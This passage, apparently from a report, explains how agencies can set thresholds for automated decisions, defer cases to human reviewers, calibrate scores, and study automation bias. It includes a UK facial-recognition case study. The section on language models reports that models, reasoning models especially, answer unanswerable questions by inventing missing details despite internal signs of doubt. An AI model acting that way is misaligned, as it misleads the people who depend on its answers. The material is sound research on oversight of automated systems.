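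The simulation assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and that harm continues while a case waits. The second assumption fits a toxic discharge or a benefit that an agency has stopped pending review. Delaying review of a seatbelt photograph does little harm, at least until any legal deadline for the notice, but the queue still matters in such cases if it makes reviewers hurry.

*Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) extends the idea in a study of customer service, where a chatbot takes each task first and a human agent follows when necessary. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) adds a model whose reliability drifts. When the model gets worse, the best policy lowers the threshold for review and lets the queue grow for a while. When arrivals and drift are together too great, no policy can maintain the safety standard without the queue growing forever. An agency in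 that position needs more reviewers or fewer flags.

### Dividing cases among reviewers

With several reviewers, sending each case to the best person available can use up that person's time on cases someone else would handle almost as well. Suppose Ana is right about 95% of car pictures and 90% of lorry pictures, while Ben is right about 90% and 60%. Each has time for one more case. If a car arrives first and goes to Ana, Ben gets the lorry, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. Giving Ben the car and Ana the lorry raises it to 1.80.

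*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for assigning a whole batch of fraud alerts at once. One model estimates the probability of fraud, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each alert. A solver then assigns the batch to minimize expected error costs without exceeding any analyst's workload limit. Training the second model requires only one analyst's decision per past alert, which is what most agencies have.

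The tests used nine simulated analysts and synthetic bank account applications generated from anonymised real ones. The method cut error costs by 8.4% on average and beat a method that assigned alerts one at a time in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, it did no better than random assignment, and the estimates of who would be right ranked the analysts' decisions worse than chance. In every scenario, missing a fraud cost about 3.5 to 88 times as much as rejecting an honest applicant. The reverse is true in the running example for fines, where missing a case costs less than a wrong accusation. Alves and colleagues found that the cost structure could change which method performed best, so an agency would have to repeat the comparison with its own costs.

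They also object to training the model and the deferral rule together, because the model may then perform poorly on the cases that would normally be deferred. In the earlier example of cars and lorries, the model that learned the rule for lorries gets all 600 cars wrong on a day when the reviewer who handles cars is ill.

*Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) builds workload limits into training by setting a minimum and a maximum share of the cases for each reviewer. The method handles missing decisions by alternating between estimating what each reviewer would have said about the cases they never saw and refitting the system to the completed data. On a photograph dataset with two simulated experts, the researchers removed 70% of each expert's labels. Accuracy, averaged over every division of work between model and experts, fell from 75.4% to 71.2% with this method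 and to 67.7% with a simpler one that used only the available labels.

On a set of medical images with three human experts, a system trained without workload limits sent 46% of all cases to the most accurate expert, who was right 99% of the time. Equal shares reduced the system's accuracy from 97.4% to 96.4%. On another dataset, with eight experts of similar skill, equal shares improved accuracy, because the unrestricted system had favoured the expert who did best in the training data but did less well on new cases. Any accuracy lost by sharing the work is therefore fairly small, and these figures probably overstate the loss, since they don't account for the favoured expert becoming less accurate under a heavy load. Nguyen and colleagues cite a radiologist who misdiagnosed a patient on a day when he read 162 cases, against an average of 50.

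### Changing staff and extra information

Reviewers also go on leave, change shifts and get tired. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows the pool of experts to differ for every case. Its system learns only whether the option it chose was right. It can't learn how good a new reviewer is without trying them, so in a small share of cases it picks at random among the available options. Under the assumptions of the proof, the average gap between the system's performance and that of the best fixed rule shrinks at least as fast as 1/T^(1/3), where T is the number of cases. A thousand times more cases would cut the guaranteed limit on that gap by a factor of ten. An enforcement agency could not adopt the random choices unchanged, because some of them would be automatic penalties. It could randomise only which reviewer gets a case, but the proof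 would then no longer apply as it stands.

A deferral can also include information the reviewer would not otherwise have, such as the result of searching the register of exemptions. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses the reviewer and the extra information together. For a given reviewer, a search is worth paying for if it reduces the expected loss by more than its fee. The same search may be worth the fee for a new clerk but not for an officer who knows the exemptions by heart.

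A natural training objective can make such a system choose the wrong reviewer. Suppose reviewer A gives a loss of 0.10 without the search and 0.90 with it, and reviewer B gives 0.20 either way. The right choice is A without the search. But the objective ranks each reviewer by twice the square root of the product of the two losses, which is 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. It picks B because it counts A's loss with the search, which A would never use. Montreuil and colleagues propose a method that avoids this fault. On two test datasets, the version trained with all the extra information had the lowest average loss at every fee they tried.

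### What the agency never sees

All these methods learn from cases with known outcomes. For an agency, those are mostly the cases its model flagged, which statisticians call the selective labels problem.

An agency might use a model to search satellite images of 10,000 farms for illegal waste storage. The model might flag 1,000 farms, and inspectors would visit only those.

| | Farms | Actual violations | Violations on record |
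|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Visited | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Not visited | 9,000 | 450 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,050 | 600 |

The 60% confirmation rate is sound because it covers only flagged farms. Almost every other figure the agency might calculate is wrong. The true base rate of violations is 10.5%, but the agency would get 60% if it counted only farms with a known outcome, and 6% if it counted unvisited farms as compliant. The model found 57% of the violations but appears to have found them all, because the only violations on record are at farms it flagged.

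Retraining can make the error persist. Suppose that 300 of the 450 missed violations are on 1,000 farms with roofed yards, which the satellite cannot see into. Nearly a third of these farms break the law, but the agency has never visited any of them. If it labels them compliant and trains a new model on those labels, the model will learn to associate roofed yards with compliance.

Lykouris and Weng show that a learning system can create such a blind spot by itself. In their example, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful. The system assigns a review of each type the highest value consistent with the data so far. But text posts stay in view for longer, so a review of a text post is worth more even under the most favourable assumption about videos. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, the reviewers never saw a video, and the platform kept the videos up. Lykouris and Weng fixed this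 by reserving a priority place in the queue, for one post at a time, for types that the system could not yet classify with confidence. The reviewers then saw enough videos for the system to learn that most were harmful.

### Random inspection

A system can reserve reviews for uncertain types only if it recognises them as uncertain, but random inspection works without that knowledge. If the agency visits 300 of the 9,000 unflagged farms at random, it should find about 15 violations. Each visited farm represents 30 unflagged farms, so the estimate is 15 × 30 = 450 missed violations. In general, if the agency inspects a case with known probability π, it weights the result by 1/π, and the weighted total is right on average.

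An estimate from a single sample can be inaccurate. With 15 violations in 300 visits, a 95% confidence interval for the number missed runs from about 230 to 670, so the model could be finding anywhere from 47% to 72% of violations. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes nearly four times as many visits.

The agency could instead use the 300 visits on farms just below the threshold. If a fifth of those farms are in violation, inspectors would find 60 violations, compared with 15 in the sample. The sample also sends inspectors to 285 farmers who did nothing wrong and whom nobody suspected. Sampling is less of a burden with a road camera, because a reviewer can look at a random sample of cleared pictures without contacting any driver.

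An agency that suspects a blind spot can get a more precise estimate from the same effort. Visiting 100 of the roofed farms and 200 of the others would narrow the interval from about 220 either side of the estimate to about 170. The agency then needs to record each farm's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. The 300 visits would turn up about 34 violations, and without the weights the agency would report that 11% of unflagged farms break the law, when the true figure is 5%.

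Weighting can also increase the variance of an estimate, because a few heavily weighted cases can dominate the total. Montreuil and colleagues prove a version of this for training data in which only some records include the extra information. Weighting by the known probabilities keeps the estimated loss correct on average, but if one record in ten includes the information, the variance due to the reviewer's errors is ten times as high. Chance differences in how many records include it add further variance.

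Random assignment also helps an agency judge its reviewers. Alves and colleagues point out that a system that gives the hardest cases to the best reviewer makes that reviewer's record look worse. They suggest periodically giving every reviewer some randomly chosen cases so that the agency can compare them on equal terms.

### Measuring what a deferral changes

An agency can test whether deferral improves decisions if it keeps the model's answer on every deferred case and later establishes the truth, so that it can compare the model's decision with the reviewer's case by case. Often, though, it has only the reviewer's decision. Comparing reviewers' accuracy on deferred cases with the model's accuracy on the rest doesn't show whether deferral helps, because the system defers the hard cases. Reviewers who are right about 85% of deferred pictures may be doing well even if the model is right about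 98% of the others.

Palomba and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, use the threshold itself for the comparison, a method known as regression discontinuity. A picture scored 0.539 is almost the same as one scored 0.541. If the agency dismisses everything below 0.54 and defers what lies just above it, any sudden change in outcomes at 0.54 is probably due to the deferral. The analyst fits a curve to the losses on each side and measures the gap where they meet:

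effect of deferring = average loss just above the threshold − average loss just below it.

For the careful reviewer, the average loss just below the threshold of 0.54 is also 0.54, from violations that the agency dismisses. Just above the threshold, the average loss is 0.34, not counting the loss assigned to the review itself. Review therefore reduces the average loss by 0.20, which equals the loss assigned to the review, as it should at the best threshold. A larger reduction would mean that the agency should defer some of the cases it now dismisses, and a smaller one would mean that it is deferring too many.

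The comparison requires knowing the correct outcome for cases on both sides of the threshold. Since nobody checks the dismissed cases, the agency has to inspect a random sample of them, which it can concentrate near the threshold. It also needs many cases near the threshold, with finely graded scores. If the scores come in coarse bands, the cases on either side may differ in more than whether they were deferred.

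The method fails if anything else changes at the same score. If an agency also sends a warning letter to everyone above 0.54, for instance, the gap combines the effects of the letter and the review. The method also fails if staff can move a score across the threshold, because the cases just above it would include those that someone had already found suspicious. An agency can handle a threshold that moves with the queue by logging the threshold used for each case and measuring each score's distance from it, but the result then mixes days when reviewers had time with days when they were rushed.

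Even a sound estimate applies only near the threshold, so it is weak evidence about pictures scored 0.80, where the reviewer's error rates may differ. It also leaves out the delay a deferred case can cause for every case behind it, including those just below another threshold or on another reviewer's desk. To account for these delays, an agency could randomly change the threshold for whole days or whole offices and compare the total losses.

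## What a confidence score must mean before a threshold rests on it

All the thresholds so far depend on a model's score being the probability of a violation. If only 60% of the pictures scored 0.83 show a violation, an agency can apply its rule correctly and still fine the wrong people or defer the wrong cases. It has to measure how often pictures with a given score show a violation, and measure again when conditions change.

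### Measuring calibration

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every score s,

P(violation | score = s) = s.

Real models are at best approximately calibrated, so *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) defines calibration with a tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.05, for example, the scores must be within 5 percentage points of the true frequencies on at least 95% of cases.

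To check calibration, an agency sorts cases with known outcomes into bins by score, then compares each bin's average score with its share of violations. Suppose it has checked 10,000 randomly chosen pictures:

| Score | Pictures | Average score | Violations | Share of violations | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.00–0.10 | 9,000 | 0.02 | 180 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 0.10–0.50 | 500 | 0.30 | 170 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
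| 0.50–0.90 | 300 | 0.70 | 195 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.90–1.00 | 200 | 0.96 | 152 | 0.76 | 0.20 |

A reliability diagram plots the share of violations against the average score. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's high scores fall below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number by weighting each gap by the bin's share of the pictures:

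ECE = 0.90 × 0.00 + 0.05 × 0.04 + 0.03 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.0075.

The average error (ECE) is less than one percentage point because 90% of the pictures are easy dismissals. But if the agency sends automatic notices for the 200 pictures scored above 0.90, it expects 8 to go to innocent drivers, and 48 do. If a wrongful penalty is ten times as bad as a missed violation, the average loss across the 200 notices is 2.40, compared with 0.47 if the same pictures went to the careful reviewer.

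A diagram can also hide the problem. The usual version, as *VOLTA* (2026) describes it, plots accuracy against the model's confidence in whichever answer it gives. This puts the 9,000 confident dismissals in the same bin as the 200 confident flags, and the bin shows 98.0% confidence and 97.5% accuracy. Errors can also cancel out in wide bins. Merging the two middle rows, for example, gives an average score of 0.45 and a violation share of 0.46. An agency should therefore plot the violation score itself, with narrow bins near its thresholds and error bars on each point. Even with 200 checked pictures, the true share of violations in the top bin could be anywhere from about 70% to 82%.

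If 1% of passengers on a road are unbelted, a model that scores every picture 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it cannot tell belted passengers from unbelted ones. The Brier score, which *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports alongside the ECE, penalises both poor calibration and failure to tell cases apart. It is the average squared difference between the model's score and the outcome, counting a violation as 1 and a lawful case as 0.

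### Recalibration

An accurate model can still be poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that advances in design and training had reduced neural networks' errors but made their probabilities worse. It also found that a simple fix, temperature scaling, often worked best. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) explains that this method divides the network's raw outputs by a constant T before softmax turns them into probabilities. The agency chooses the T that best fits its checked cases. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, so T = 2 turns 0.83 into 0.69. The pictures stay in the same order, so recalibration cannot help a model distinguish a dark belt from a dark coat.

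No single constant could correct all the scores in the table. A T of about 2.76 would correct the top bin from 0.96 to 0.76, but it would also raise 0.02 to 0.20 and make 9,000 sound dismissals look doubtful. Replacing each score with the share of violations in its bin would work better for these scores, provided the agency has checked enough cases in every bin.

### New regions, seasons and sensors

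Take a detector that flags 90% of violations (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of lawful cases (its specificity). An agency might try it at sites where violations are common, then use it everywhere. For every 1,000 cases:

| Base rate | True flags | False flags | Confirmation rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% |

The confirmation rate falls when the base rate falls, as with the motorway camera, so a reviewer who learned to trust the detector's flags at the trial sites would now be wrong to trust them.

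The scores need correcting as well. If only the proportions of violations and lawful cases have changed, and each kind looks as it did before, Bayes' rule gives the correction. Writing odds for p / (1 − p),

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate).

Lowering the base rate from 20% to 2% multiplies the odds by about 0.08, so the passenger scored 0.83 now has a 28% chance of being unbelted. A picture would need an original score of 0.992 for the true probability to reach 0.91, the point at which a fine becomes a better choice than a dismissal.

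The formula fails if the pictures themselves change. Low winter sun may put more glare on windscreens, a new lens may blur the edge of a seat belt, and bare soil in one region may resemble cleared forest in another. The detector might then flag 15% of lawful cases instead of 5%, and the agency can find this out only by checking outcomes. It needs a random sample from the new setting, including pictures with low scores. Until it has one, it should send a reviewer every case that would otherwise lead to an automatic penalty.

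An agency can do some of this testing in advance. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* measured calibration on deliberately corrupted photographs, and the agency could do the same with archived pictures taken in fog or at dusk. A sudden rise in the share of pictures flagged is also a warning, although a steady share does not prove that nothing has changed.

### The same score in different groups

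Good calibration overall can conceal opposite errors in different groups. Suppose half of the pictures scored 0.80 show cars and half show lorries, and that violations make up 95% of the cars and 65% of the lorries. The average is exactly 80%. Calibration within groups rules this out by requiring, for each group g,

P(violation | score = s, group = g) = s.

An agency may also want the model to make errors at the same rate in every group, but it cannot always have both. The detector above had the same sensitivity and specificity at both base rates, yet its flags were correct 82% of the time at one and 27% at the other. If error rates are equal but base rates differ, a flag is more likely to be correct in the group with the higher base rate, unless the model never flags a lawful case.

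Abstention can widen differences in accuracy between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained models on five datasets and had them answer only when confident. Average accuracy rose on all five. On a dataset of sentence pairs, answering only the half of cases where the model was most confident raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the group with the lowest accuracy, and from 77% to 95% in the group with the next lowest. The gap between the two groups grew from 12 points to 20. When the models classified celebrity photographs by hair colour, accuracy in the lowest-accuracy group fell as the models abstained more.

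The usual cause is a shortcut in the training data. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung by inserting a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube on an X-ray instead of the fluid. It then fails on untreated patients, and can do so with high confidence. If the model gets 30 of 100 such cases right and 30 wrong with high confidence, and 30 right and 10 wrong with low confidence, its accuracy is 60%. Abstaining on the 40 low-confidence cases lowers its accuracy on the rest to 50%.

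Jones and colleagues also compared each model with a hypothetical one that gave the same number of right and wrong answers as the real model but spread them across cases without regard to group. The real models did worse than the hypothetical ones for the worst-served group. As a remedy, they trained the models to be about equally accurate in every group before adding abstention, and abstaining then improved accuracy in every group. This training requires knowing which group each training case belongs to, which many agencies don't record.

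### The match threshold in UK police searches

British police use software to compare photographs of unidentified suspects with about 19 million custody photographs. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and returns the faces that score above a threshold. A dispute over that threshold became public in December 2025.

The score's meaning has to come from tests because the score is not a probability. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a study the Home Office commissioned, used photographs of 401 actors and volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. It included 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

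| Threshold | Right person found, if present | False match, if absent: everyone | Black women | White women |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

If one in ten of the people police search for were in the database, a match at a threshold of 0.80 would be correct about 99% of the time for white women and 53% of the time for Black women.

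Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the order a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

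These percentages count all matches returned, whether or not they were correct. In the laboratory's test, 92% of true matches still scored above 0.90. If true matches scored as high in police searches, and the new threshold was no higher than 0.90, at most about 15% of searches had a true match to find, and most of the original 56% were false leads. But police often search with blurred or badly angled images, which may lower the scores of true matches, so the forces may have lost correct leads too. To find out, they would have to record each lead's score and whether it proved correct. Police inspectors reported in November 2026 that officers did not always log their searches, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by a company that sells such software. It gives the inspectors' count as 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at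 least one possible match.

The Home Office and the police chiefs declined to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's study reports a success rate of over 99% at the operational setting when the person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, that success rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

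The case for a low threshold is that a match is only a lead. The Home Office says that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both examine each match and look for other evidence before anyone acts. If they reliably do this, a false match takes up little more than their time, while a missed one may leave a serious crime unsolved. The inspectors' findings weaken this argument. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), citing the Guardian's account of their report, quotes their finding that some investigators did not know a match required further enquiries before enforcement action. Reviewing these matches is also harder than reviewing random pairs of photographs, because the software has picked out the faces that look most alike.

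A higher threshold reduces false matches in every group, but it widens the relative differences between groups. Each group's share of false matches also depends on who is searched for. At a threshold of 0.70, with equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the top false matches and white men 4%. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to follow arrest numbers, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose to 29%.

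None of these thresholds carries over to other software. A parliamentary briefing by POST reports that some live police systems, which scan passers-by, use a threshold of 0.6. It also reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were correct. Different algorithms produce scores on different scales, so the 0.6 cannot be read as laxer than the 0.80 in the table. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm for the custody database and reports that, at some settings, the algorithm shows no significant differences between groups. Police will need to find those settings again for the photographs they actually use.

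### Thresholds with a guaranteed error limit

An agency can set a threshold without calibrated scores by testing candidate thresholds directly on checked cases. One method, conformal risk control, limits the average loss per case. It needs a loss that has a known maximum and never increases when the threshold rises. Let the loss be 1 when the system automatically penalises a lawful case and 0 otherwise. With n checked cases and a limit of α, the agency picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

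(wrongful penalties among the checked cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 allows for the worst outcome in the next case. With 2,000 checked cases and a limit of 0.5%, the agency needs a threshold that would wrongly penalise no more than nine of them. The chance that the next case ends in a wrongful automatic penalty is then at most 0.5%, averaged over all the samples the agency might have drawn.

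That limit is a share of all cases, so for a million pictures it allows 5,000 wrongful penalties. An agency might prefer to limit the share of penalties that are wrongful, but raising the threshold can increase or decrease that share, so the basic method does not apply.

Another method, Learn then Test, can handle it. Suppose the agency wants to be 95% certain that no more than 5% of its automatic penalties are wrongful. It lists its candidate thresholds from strictest to loosest, starts with the strictest and checks 200 randomly chosen cases that score above it. If 5% of such cases were lawful, a sample of 200 would contain four or fewer lawful cases only 2.6% of the time, and five or fewer 6.2% of the time. The threshold therefore passes if the agency finds at most four lawful cases. The agency then tests each looser threshold in turn, stops at the first failure and uses the last one that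 passed. Fixing the order beforehand matters because an agency that tried 20 thresholds and kept whichever did best could be relying on luck.

Both guarantees hold only if the checked cases and the future ones are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint probability. A random sample from the same cameras and season roughly meets this condition. A sample from last summer's cameras doesn't meet it for this winter's, and neither do cases that staff chose to check because they looked suspicious. As with learning to defer, the labels must also record whether a violation occurred, not just whether a belt was visible.

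The guarantees are also averages across everyone the system judges. A system can meet a 5% limit overall with 2% for cars and 20% for lorries if lorries are few. To guarantee the limit for lorries, the agency has to test thresholds on lorries alone, which may mean checking another 200 pictures for each threshold.

### Scores that a reviewer can use

When a person makes the decision, even perfect calibration may not be enough. Reviewers form their own impression of a case and sometimes have information the model lacks. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational person becomes more willing to act as either their own confidence or the model's rises. They prove that, for some perfectly calibrated models, nobody who behaves this way can make the best decisions.

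Suppose a reviewer can see a driver's exemption records, and the model gives 200 pictures a score of 0.60 and another 200 a score of 0.80:

| Reviewer's own view | Score 0.60 | Score 0.80 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Doubtful | 50 violations in 100 (50%) | 20 in 50 (40%) |
| Fairly sure | 70 in 100 (70%) | 140 in 150 (93%) |
| All pictures | 120 in 200 (60%) | 160 in 200 (80%) |

Although the model is calibrated at both scores, when the reviewer is doubtful, a violation is less likely at a score of 0.80 than at 0.60. This could happen if the reviewer's doubts about high-scoring pictures mostly came from exemptions, which the model cannot detect. If a case were worth pursuing when the probability of a violation was 45% or more, a doubtful reviewer should pursue the picture at 0.60 and drop the one at 0.80, which few people would think to do.

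The proposed solution is to calibrate the model separately for each level of the reviewer's confidence. The reviewer records a view before seeing the score, and the system then displays 50% or 40% when they are doubtful and 70% or 93% when they are fairly sure. Higher numbers now always mean a higher probability, and a simple cut-off gives the best decisions. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez compared four model-assisted tasks, and their results suggest that people decided better when the model's confidence had this property. This is weak evidence because the tasks differ in other ways. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) also links this property to how useful the assistance is.

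The best way to display an AI's predictions may depend on the purpose. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), novices practised judging probabilities while seeing predictions from an AI that was about 94% accurate, and later took a test without it. The researchers displayed the same AI's predictions in three ways and concluded that practice with an AI can improve people's own judgment, but that the best-calibrated display is not necessarily the best one to learn from. An agency might therefore train new reviewers with one display and give them another for casework.

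### Language models and missing information

An agency might ask a language model whether a farm's file supports an exemption, or ask a vision-language model, which also accepts images, what a photograph shows. These models usually answer in words, so they abstain by replying that the information is insufficient.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions had no known answer, while others rested on a false premise or lacked a necessary detail. Models abstained on anywhere from almost none of the unanswerable questions in one medical dataset to nearly all in a set of questions with unknown answers. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. The models seldom abstained on questions they could have answered, so their main fault was answering when they should not have.

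Training models to reason at length made this worse. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often invented the missing detail and gave a firm answer even when their written reasoning contained signs of doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models can detect internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to abstain. A better system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model, increased abstention in Kirichenko and colleagues' tests but did not eliminate the problem.

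The way developers score answers may encourage models to guess. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, and abstaining earns none. If each wrong answer instead loses k points, guessing is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above k / (1 + k). With k = 9, the model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure, which is the same threshold Chow's rule gives when the penalty for abstaining is a tenth of the penalty for an error.

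*AbstentionBench* tested models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so its rates are a poor guide to current models. Its method is still useful, though. Kirichenko and colleagues created some of the unanswerable questions by deleting the context needed to solve ordinary mathematics and science problems. An agency could take 200 closed files, remove the page that decided each case and count how often the model flags that something is missing.

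Another possible confidence score is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times. This score needs a reliability diagram like any other, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

Vision-language models can also fail on pictures that people find easy. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 questions on tasks such as counting, reading text and tracking objects, with checks that people can answer them. The models showed consistent weaknesses. A reviewer could correct such mistakes in seconds, but a rule based on the model's confidence will flag those pictures for review only if the model is less confident about them. An agency can test this by having staff label a random sample of pictures and checking how confident the model was when it was wrong.

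## Experiments on people who check machine recommendations

The careful reviewer in the earlier examples has the same error rates whatever the model recommends. Real reviewers usually see the model's answer before giving their own, and it can change where they look and what they decide. Psychologists have measured this effect since the 1990s, first in simulated cockpits and later in tasks based on bail, lending, hiring and police work.

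### Omission and commission

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, leads to two kinds of error. People make an error of omission when they overlook a problem because the machine did not report it, as when a reviewer misses a violation in a picture that the model has cleared. They make an error of commission when they act on a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when a reviewer upholds a false flag.

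In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on both errors, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew simulated flights, tracking a target with a joystick while they watched a map and four gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments never were. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a false instruction on another six.

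Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the false instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. On average they thought the aid caught 81% of events when it caught 94%, so overconfidence in the aid does not explain their errors.

The aid still improved their overall performance, from about 84 to 89 correct responses in 100. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a similar result with 40 clinicians who looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. An enforcement agency can't rely on average accuracy alone, because review is supposed to protect people when the AI flags them wrongly.

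Professional pilots made the same kind of error. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all the pilots in one set of simulated flights shut down an engine when the warning system falsely announced a fire. They knew of five other signs of fire they could check, and they later wrote in a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough evidence. Asking reviewers how they check flags may therefore reveal little about what they do.

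A reviewer can accept a wrong recommendation without looking at the other evidence, after looking at that evidence and discounting it, or after looking at it without taking it in. Requiring reviewers to open every picture prevents only the first case.

Some people resist wrong advice better than Skitka's students did. In *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, 24 participants each made 2,400 judgments about whether aircraft would pass too close to each other, with or without an aid that was right 90% of the time. The advice made them more accurate, and they seldom misused it. Skitka's students had to steer with a joystick at the same time, and divided attention may explain part of the difference.

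### Following a risk score

A reviewer who sees a score can adjust their own judgment partway toward it. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) measured how far people do this in an experiment with 554 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 American defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or be rearrested if released before trial. Some participants also saw the prediction of a risk model that Green and Chen had built to resemble those used in American courts.

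With an estimate of 50% as the cut-off for predicting a violation, the false-positive rate was 17.7% for people who did not see the model's prediction, 14.8% for people who did and 10.1% for the model alone. Seeing the prediction helped, but most participants would have done better by copying it. They were also bad at judging when to depart from it. More confident participants did slightly worse, and participants' opinions of the model's accuracy were unrelated to its accuracy on the cases they had seen.

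Participants also used the model differently depending on the defendant's race. When its prediction was higher than the average unaided estimate, they moved 68% of the way towards it for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants. In absolute terms, the model raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a small difference that could be due to chance. There was clearer evidence that participants went above the model's figure more often for Black defendants (30% of predictions) than for white defendants (22%).

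Green and Chen attribute this second pattern to double counting. Participants raised their estimates for defendants with more previous arrests and convictions, which the model had already taken into account. Black defendants in the data had more of both. A tax official could make the same mistake by becoming more suspicious of someone with a high fraud score because of their history of late returns, when the late returns had produced that score.

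### Advice that matches what the reviewer already thinks

Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits one's existing beliefs. In one pair of experiments, participants received predictions of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. They showed no general automation bias, but were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. It is uncertain whether civil servants would show the same bias.

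*‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. This could help them catch a faulty recommendation, but it also means a fair system may not correct an officer's own bias.

Selective adherence could lead to unequal outcomes even when the model is even-handed. Suppose the model wrongly flags 100 people in each of two groups. If reviewers override 90 flags in one group but only 70 in the group they find more suspicious, 10 people in the first group and 30 in the second receive wrongful penalties.

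The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a model that they knew could discriminate (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. Some had no advice, while others had advice from either a "fair" model, which ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one, which used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned those using the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and showed them how it graded each applicant's gender.

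The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic model from discriminating. The fair model reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians Italian ones, and people could override the fair model to suit those preferences. People may not have followed either model closely. The EU Policy Lab (2024), which ran the study, wrote in an early summary that the overseers had largely ignored the advice.

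Payment may also have affected the results. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had performed well in an earlier task, and the generic model predicted that performance more accurately (about 92%, compared with 85% for the fair model). Some people may have followed the generic model for the money rather than through inattention. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

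### When the model is rarely wrong

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. This happens partly because people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner and conclude more readily that nothing is there. A person checking a model's flags is searching for the model's mistakes. Improving the model makes those mistakes rarer, which can make the reviewer worse at catching the ones that remain.

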